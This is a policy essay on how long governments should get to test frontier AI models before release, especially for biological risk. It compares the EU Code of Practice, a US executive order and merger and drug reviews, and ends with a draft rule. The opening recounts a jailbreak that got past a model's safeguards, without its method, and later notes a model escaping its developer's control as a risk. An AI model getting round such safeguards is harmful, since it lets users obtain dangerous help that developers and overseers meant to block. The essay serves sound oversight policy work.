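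*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

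#### What remains in dispute

The main disagreement is about how serious Amazon's finding was. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. An outside security expert who read Amazon's report also concluded that it did not justify export controls, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* (2026).

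Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the technique. Anthropic disputes this and says the White House never raised it with the company. The government did not publish the letter or its evidence at the time, so most of the public technical case comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. That case is fairly convincing about Amazon's report, but it cannot rule out that officials had other information.

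People disagree less about whether a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic supports such a power under a process set out in law, and thezvi thinks the White House needs it if it has a good reason. They object to the evidence and the procedure in this case.

The dispute was about hacking, where claims are comparatively easy to check. Anthropic could give the same code to other models and see whether they found the same flaws. If someone reported on a Thursday night that a model's biology filters had failed, officials could compare its answers with those of older models. But they could not find out by Friday whether its instructions worked in a laboratory, so they would need experts who could judge quickly whether the model had added anything dangerous.

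Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a technique takes users beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still take and how easily others could discover the technique. These questions are reasonable for biology too, but evaluators would struggle to answer the first because they have little evidence of what existing models let novices do in a laboratory.

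#### What it did to testing time

The episode gave developers a reason to involve the government earlier. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, but did not commit to a number of days. It also promised that its technical staff would work alongside the evaluators.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies wanted a fixed process instead of case-by-case decisions.

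Without knowing how the government will use test findings after release, a developer cannot know what a longer testing window would gain it. Government testers had access to Fable 5 before launch, and the government still restricted the model three days after release. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls. A company may still decide that more testing is worth the delay, but it would have a stronger reason to wait if the government took evaluators' findings into account when a new complaint arrived.

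## How to write a rule on testing time

After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a fixed process. The EU Code of Practice already sets a minimum of 20 business days for testing before release, and an American executive order sets a maximum of 30 days. The two periods are almost equally long, but only the European rule covers biology.

### What the EU Code requires

An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the people and resources that good tests need. It requires developers who sign the Code to give evaluators time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The right amount of time depends on the risk and on how new the test method is, but the appendix gives the example of "at least 20 business days", which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation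 methods".

The Code gives 20 days only as an example, so it is less strict than a legal minimum. A developer could justify 10 days for a question set that the evaluators have run many times. Evaluators could ask for far more than 20 days for a trial with novices, since the Code lists studies of human uplift as a method. A developer that gave every evaluator five days for every test would find this much harder to justify, because it would be treating most cases as exceptions.

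The 20 days must come before launch, because the tests are part of a risk assessment that the developer must finish before putting the model on the market. The 20 days apply to both the developer's own testers and outside evaluators. A developer must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or unless it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer cannot count those days as testing time.

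The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign must meet them another way. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the Act's threshold, $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

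The Code doesn't give CAISI or UK AISI a right to 20 days of testing. The developer chooses its outside evaluator, and it could appoint a government institute, provided the institute is independent of the company.

The EU AI Office's own tests come under a different law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since August 10, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission requests access to a model, it sets the developer's deadline for providing it, but the articles on access set no minimum length for the tests that follow. The Commission can, however, require the same access that the developer's employees have, specify how fast the connection must be, and make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests.

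The Office will probably start most of its tests after launch. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to give the Office a full report on the model until launch day. A developer acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report. The Commission can keep a model off the market only if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so an unfinished test would not be enough.

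Outside evaluations also have a standard, AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. They object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies which kind of access evaluators need in which situations. Words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" leave evaluators to negotiate the details for each model, often shortly before launch.

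### What the American order allows

The American figure comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model passes the threshold, the developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

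A developer can comply with the order by providing two days of access, or none. If it offered the full 30 calendar days, evaluators would have 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the same as the European figure. But the order would not support an evaluator's request for a 31st day.

The number of days changed during drafting. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The White House postponed that draft in late May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the version the president signed. A 14-day limit would have been too short for the 20-day schedule set out earlier, while 90 days would have allowed a small study with novices but not a large laboratory trial.

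The order's 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. This is good for biology because the government can finish testing before anyone outside the company could misuse the model. However, Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, quotes a Wired report that companies can submit models up to 30 days before public release. If the finished framework works that way, partners could be using the model while the government is still testing it.

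Outsiders can't check, because the framework is secret. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that when officials completed it on August 3, they did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. Masnick, citing Axios, says the White House has no plan to publish it, and CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies got an overview at the White House, while smaller developers and independent evaluators have had to rely on press reports.

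The order does not mention biology. Stanciuc describes the August framework, too, as a test of hacking capabilities. The unpublished text could contain a biological trigger, but the order does not require one.

### American proposals that include biology

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, but several proposals were circulating. Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing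 their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

The 72-hour limit makes evaluators report faster but does not give them longer to test. The word "imminent" is also hard to apply to biological risk. Evaluators might show in four weeks that a model helps novices plan dangerous work, but those novices would still need materials, equipment and months in a laboratory. A judge could reasonably decide that even a serious danger is not imminent when so many steps remain. A capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, would be easier to apply because evaluators can test for it.

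The bill is an early draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that it was pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that House members introduced in the summer.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that is closer to a rule on testing before release. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including chemical and biological threats. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would have to verify that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. Neither MeriTalk's account of this framework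 nor the two accounts of Anthropic's bill mentions a minimum number of days for testing.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't settle the matter either. The companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the approach but says companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. A developer that publicly promised evaluators 20 business days might therefore risk legal action if it gave them five.

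### One model under both rules

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose model that is better than any earlier one at planning virology experiments, but no better at hacking than last year's models. The company has signed the EU Code. Outside evaluators get working access on Monday, February 1, 2027, and the company wants to launch on Monday, March 1.

In the United States, the company asks the government whether the model is covered. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so the model is not covered and the order provides no testing period. CAISI may still test the model if it has an agreement with the company, but the two of them decide how long CAISI gets.

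In Europe, every signatory has to assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company may compare the new model with one it has already assessed. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it might be able to skip outside tests for hacking but can't skip them for biology, where the new model has higher scores. The evaluators get 20 business days, from February 1 to February 26, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

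If the evaluators find that the model gives novices significant help, the company may launch only after it decides for itself that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It must send the AI Office a full report on March 1, or by March 22 if it sends an interim one first. The outside evaluators would then have had four weeks and CAISI perhaps one, and the AI Office might not have started.

If the model were instead excellent at hacking and ordinary at biology, the American government could have it for 30 days. Leading models tend to be strong at both, so many that are dangerous in biology will probably pass the cyber threshold anyway. GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. The gap in the American order is most serious for models that companies train specifically for biology. If such a model is too narrow to count as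 general-purpose, the EU Code doesn't cover it either.

### How merger and drug reviews use deadlines

Governments have long made companies wait while officials review their plans. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days. The agency reviewing the deal can issue one "second request" for information, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. To stop the deal, the agency has to go to court.

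The FDA first has 60 days to check whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA's review target of ten months, or six for a priority drug, starts only after those 60 days. The table compares these two periods with the rules for AI models.

| | US merger review | US drug review | EU Code | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
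| What starts the clock | Complete filings | The end of the 60-day check | Not defined | Not defined |
| Usual length | 30 days | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | At least 20 business days | At most 30 days |
| Extension | Once, through a second request | 3 months after a major amendment | More time if the risk or method needs it | None mentioned |
| If time runs out | The companies may merge | The drug stays off the market until the FDA decides | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | The developer may release the model |

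Neither of the older time limits starts running until officials have what they need. This is the easiest feature to copy, and it would stop a developer from using up the testing period by providing a model that refuses every question or a connection that keeps failing.

The lengths of these reviews are less useful as a guide, because merger officials, like FDA reviewers, mostly examine evidence that already exists. A 30-day merger review therefore doesn't show that 30 days is enough for a biological test.

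### Choosing which models to test

A rule can select models by the computing power used to train them. This figure is easy to check and hard to dispute, and the developer knows it months ahead. But computing power is a crude guide to biological ability, and the EU's threshold could soon include many models far from the frontier. If 100 of them launched in one year and each took one team 20 business days to test, an evaluator would need about nine teams, each working 220 days a year.

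Selecting by company size limits how many developers a testing rule covers. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This would spare small firms the cost of long evaluations, but it would miss a small company with an unusually capable biology model.

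A capability test measures the danger more directly. The American government could add a classified biological benchmark to the cyber one, and CAISI would be a natural body to run it because its remit already includes biosecurity. But many quick biological tests are saturated, so a benchmark built from them would either cover every new flagship model or fail to separate the worrying ones.

If a rule compares each new model with the last one that evaluators tested in full, it doesn't need to set an absolute score, and small improvements don't add up unnoticed. The EU Code similarly requires a "safe reference model" to have gone through the full assessment or to have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025.

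The comparison needs a margin for chance. Suppose the rule uses five biological tests and a new model triggers a full evaluation if it does significantly better on any of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, a model that is no better than its predecessor would trigger an evaluation

$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

of the time. An evaluator with enough staff can accept that. One with a single biology team could require a clear improvement on two tests, and would then miss some models that had improved sharply at only one dangerous skill.

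Developers will usually run these comparisons because they have the model first. They would gain from a low score, so the evaluator should choose the tests and settings and rerun a sample of the tests.

Open-weight models need a lower threshold, because nobody can withdraw them after release. A reasonable threshold is being better at biology than every open-weight model already available. Holding back a model that falls short of this would do little to stop someone who could download an equally good one. The security section of the EU Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, for the same reason.

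### Starting the clock

The testing period could begin when the developer announces the model or notifies the government. Everyone can verify that date, but evaluators can't start testing until they have the model. If the developer notifies the government on March 1 and provides a helpful-only version on March 15, a 20-day period that began with the notice leaves six days to test that version.

The better starting point for the testing period is when evaluators have working access to a near-final version of the model, but the rule needs to define both terms. Evaluators have working access when they can log in, use the model with and without its safeguards, see its reasoning and run their tests at an agreed speed. The European regulation on the AI Office's tests is a useful precedent, because it lets the Commission specify minimum speed and capacity when it requests access. A model is near-final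 when the developer plans no further training or new tools that would materially change what it can do. The filters may still be changing, since evaluators can test those last.

Evaluators could abuse this by complaining about small faults to gain time. A drafter can limit this by giving them two business days to report what is missing. If they report nothing, the testing period counts from the first day.

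Developers may object that a near-final version exists only shortly before launch, so the rule forces them to hold back a finished product. To shorten the delay, the rule could allow up to half of the 20-business-day window to be spent testing an earlier checkpoint, with at least ten business days left for the near-final version. The launch could then come up to two weeks sooner than if all the testing had to be done on the near-final version.

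### Setting the minimum

Twenty business days is a sensible starting point for testing a model with new biological capabilities. That is long enough to run agent tasks repeatedly, attack the safeguards thoroughly and check the repairs. Companies that signed the EU Code have already accepted this period, so an American or British rule that set the same period would not add another timetable.

Requiring the same testing period for every model would waste time on minor updates and plainly weaker models. The rule could let evaluators end testing early if their first results confirm that a model is weaker. This is safer than letting the developer decide beforehand that five days are enough.

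A rule could instead list the required tests and keep the window open until evaluators finish them. The window would then last only as long as it takes to gather the evidence, so faster evaluators would let the developer release the model sooner. But a developer couldn't plan a launch around it, and an understaffed government office could delay a model for months. Setting a minimum number of days as well as a list of required tests is more predictable. With the list, evaluators also couldn't spend a 20-day window just on question sets that take hours to run.

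No practical minimum testing period will be long enough for a large laboratory trial. For a hosted model, evaluators can run the trial after release if the developer agrees to act on the result. For an open-weight model, the developer could host the model itself for several months, then publish the weights once the trial is over. The EU Code lists this kind of staged release among its examples of safeguards. Staged release would delay researchers who need to run the model on their own computers, though they could use the hosted version in the meantime.

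Counting in business days keeps holidays from reducing the time for testing. If access opened on Monday, December 14, 2026, a window of 30 calendar days would end on January 12 and contain 22 weekdays. An evaluator whose office closed from December 24 to January 1 would have only 15 working days.

The minimum testing period can easily become the usual one, because developers will plan their launches around it. Research on drug review deadlines suggests that evaluators may then feel pressure to settle open questions in the last few days. A rule can reduce that pressure by making it routine to grant a short extension.

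### Extending the window

Evaluators know best which questions are still open, so there is a good case for letting them decide on extensions. But they can nearly always find something more to test, and the losses from a delay fall on others. A minister can weigh the evidence against those losses and answer to the public for the decision, but could also use the power in an unrelated quarrel with a company. A court gives the developer the most protection, but it is slow, and judges would have to rule on partly classified evidence.

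These options can work in sequence. The evaluator could extend the window once, by up to ten business days, with written reasons. Any further delay would need the developer's consent or a decision by a minister or court. In merger review, companies can consent to a delay by withdrawing their filing and resubmitting it, which gives officials another 30 days and is often better for the companies than a long formal investigation. A developer with one unresolved biological result might likewise prefer two more weeks of testing to a public dispute.

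The grounds should be written down before testing starts, in line with Panjabi's call to agree in advance on what would trigger action. The table shows how a testing agreement might do this, and its fourth row uses one of his warning signs.

| What the evaluators find | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| All biological results are at or below those of the last fully tested model | End the window early |
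| The access failed for more than a day | Add the lost days |
| A result is close to a threshold and changes with the set-up | Extend by up to ten business days |
| Novices solve experimental problems that normally need an expert | Hold the general release until the safeguards withstand a full round of attacks |
| The model replaces scarce expertise in designing new agents | Brief ministers at once and restrict the model to vetted users, or hold it back |

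The last two rows would still require judgement, because no one has agreed on how many novices have to succeed or how experts should score a new design. Even a rough figure would help, because the parties could argue about it before they know which answer would suit them. For instance, they might agree that the fourth row applies if at least a third of the novices in a paper-based study produce a plan that two independent experts consider workable.

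Each government should also have its own testing window, so that if CAISI extends its testing by ten days, UK AISI does not lose ten days from a window that has already started. Starting all the windows on the same day would protect the second institute's testing time better than a promise to share results.

### When the model changes

Restarting the testing period after every change would give a developer a reason not to repair a weak filter on day 15, but without any restarts, the developer could release a stronger model than the one evaluators tested.

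Under the EU Code, a developer that deliberately changes a released model so much that its earlier safety case no longer holds must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. The Code's examples of relevant changes are further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. A rule on testing time can apply the same standard to changes made during the testing window, with the extra time depending on what changed. For example, a new filter might add three business days, while further training might add ten.

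Drug review works similarly. A major amendment can add three months to the FDA's target date, but it does not restart the review.

Evaluators often don't know what developers have changed in a model. The rule should therefore require developers to provide a list of changes with each new checkpoint and a signed statement on launch day that identifies the released version. If the evaluators later find a material change missing from the list, their report should no longer count as a test of that model.

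### When time runs out

A rule that sets a deadline must also specify what happens if the government misses it. In merger review, the companies may complete the deal if the government does nothing by the deadline, so officials have to work quickly and justify any challenge. The same default for AI testing would protect developers from an understaffed or obstructive government office. But it would also allow a dangerous model to be released if the evaluators were too slow, and it might tempt a developer to answer their questions late.

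A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its target date. The same rule for AI would remove developers' incentive to stall until the testing period ends. But a government could then block a model indefinitely by never finishing its tests, without having to show that the model was dangerous. CAISI and UK AISI also have no legal power to impose such a rule.

As a compromise, the rule could allow a limited release if the testing period ends before the biological tests are finished. The developer could launch the model on its own servers with strong biology filters and offer the full biology features only to vetted users. Most customers would get what they wanted, and the developer could still withdraw the model. The limits would end when the evaluators reported their results, or after a further fixed period. This works only if the evaluators have already tested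 the filters, so they should test those before running the less urgent capability tests.

For open-weight models, the default should be to wait, because developers can't limit a release once anyone can download the model. A fixed end to the wait, perhaps 40 business days after the testing window closes, would keep the government from using delay as a ban. To stop the release after that date, the government would need evidence and the legal power to do so.

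In either case, the evaluators should describe an unfinished test as unfinished. A developer should not be able to advertise "tested by the government" when the government ran only a third of the tests it had planned.

### What to publish

The European and American rules differ most in what the public can learn from them. The EU Code is public, and its signatories must tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave their evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their model report if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so the length of the testing window may never become public.

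The Code also protects outside evaluators who study a model after release. A developer may not delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Reports from outside evaluators who test a model before release go into the file for the AI Office, but confidentiality agreements still apply.

On the day a model launches, a government could publish when it got working access, which versions it tested, how many business days it had, which planned tests it didn't complete and whether anyone extended the testing window. None of this would help someone make a weapon, and the developer would no longer need to hide the launch date from rivals. The government would still have good reason to keep some biological findings secret, because a report that named the step where the model gave the most help could guide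 an attacker.

The rule should also be public, including the number of days, the starting point and the grounds for an extension. Keeping these secret leaves smaller developers unable to prepare. Keeping a benchmark secret is defensible, because developers could train a model to do well on published questions, but secrecy about the rule has no comparable benefit.

### A possible text

The following draft combines these choices. Apart from the 20 business days, its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

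> 1. This rule applies to a model that does clearly better than the last fully tested model on the agreed biological tests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it applies to a model that does better than every open-weight model already available.
> 2. The testing window opens when the evaluator can use the model with and without safeguards, at the agreed speed. The evaluator has two business days to report any problem with access.
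> 3. The window lasts at least 20 business days, including at least ten on a near-final version. The evaluator may end it early in writing.
> 4. The evaluator may extend the window once, by up to ten business days, on grounds agreed before it opened.
> 5. The developer must list every change to the model. The evaluator has at least three more business days after a change to the safeguards, and ten after further training or new tools.
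> 6. If the agreed tests are unfinished when the window closes, the developer may release the model only on its own servers and may offer full biology features only to vetted users. These limits end when the evaluator reports, or after 40 business days.
> 7. On launch day the evaluator publishes the dates, the versions tested, the tests not completed and any extension.

The hypothetical virology model would qualify under the first clause, regardless of its hacking score. If evaluators got access on February 1 and the tests went well, the model could launch on March 1. If they used their extension, it would launch on March 15.

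CAISI and UK AISI could put most of this into their existing agreements with developers, without waiting for new laws. The sixth clause is the hardest to secure through a voluntary agreement, because a company under pressure from a rival could leave just when the limit began to cost it money. A public promise would make leaving more embarrassing, and perhaps legally risky in the United States, but a government that wants to be sure of the limit would need a statute.
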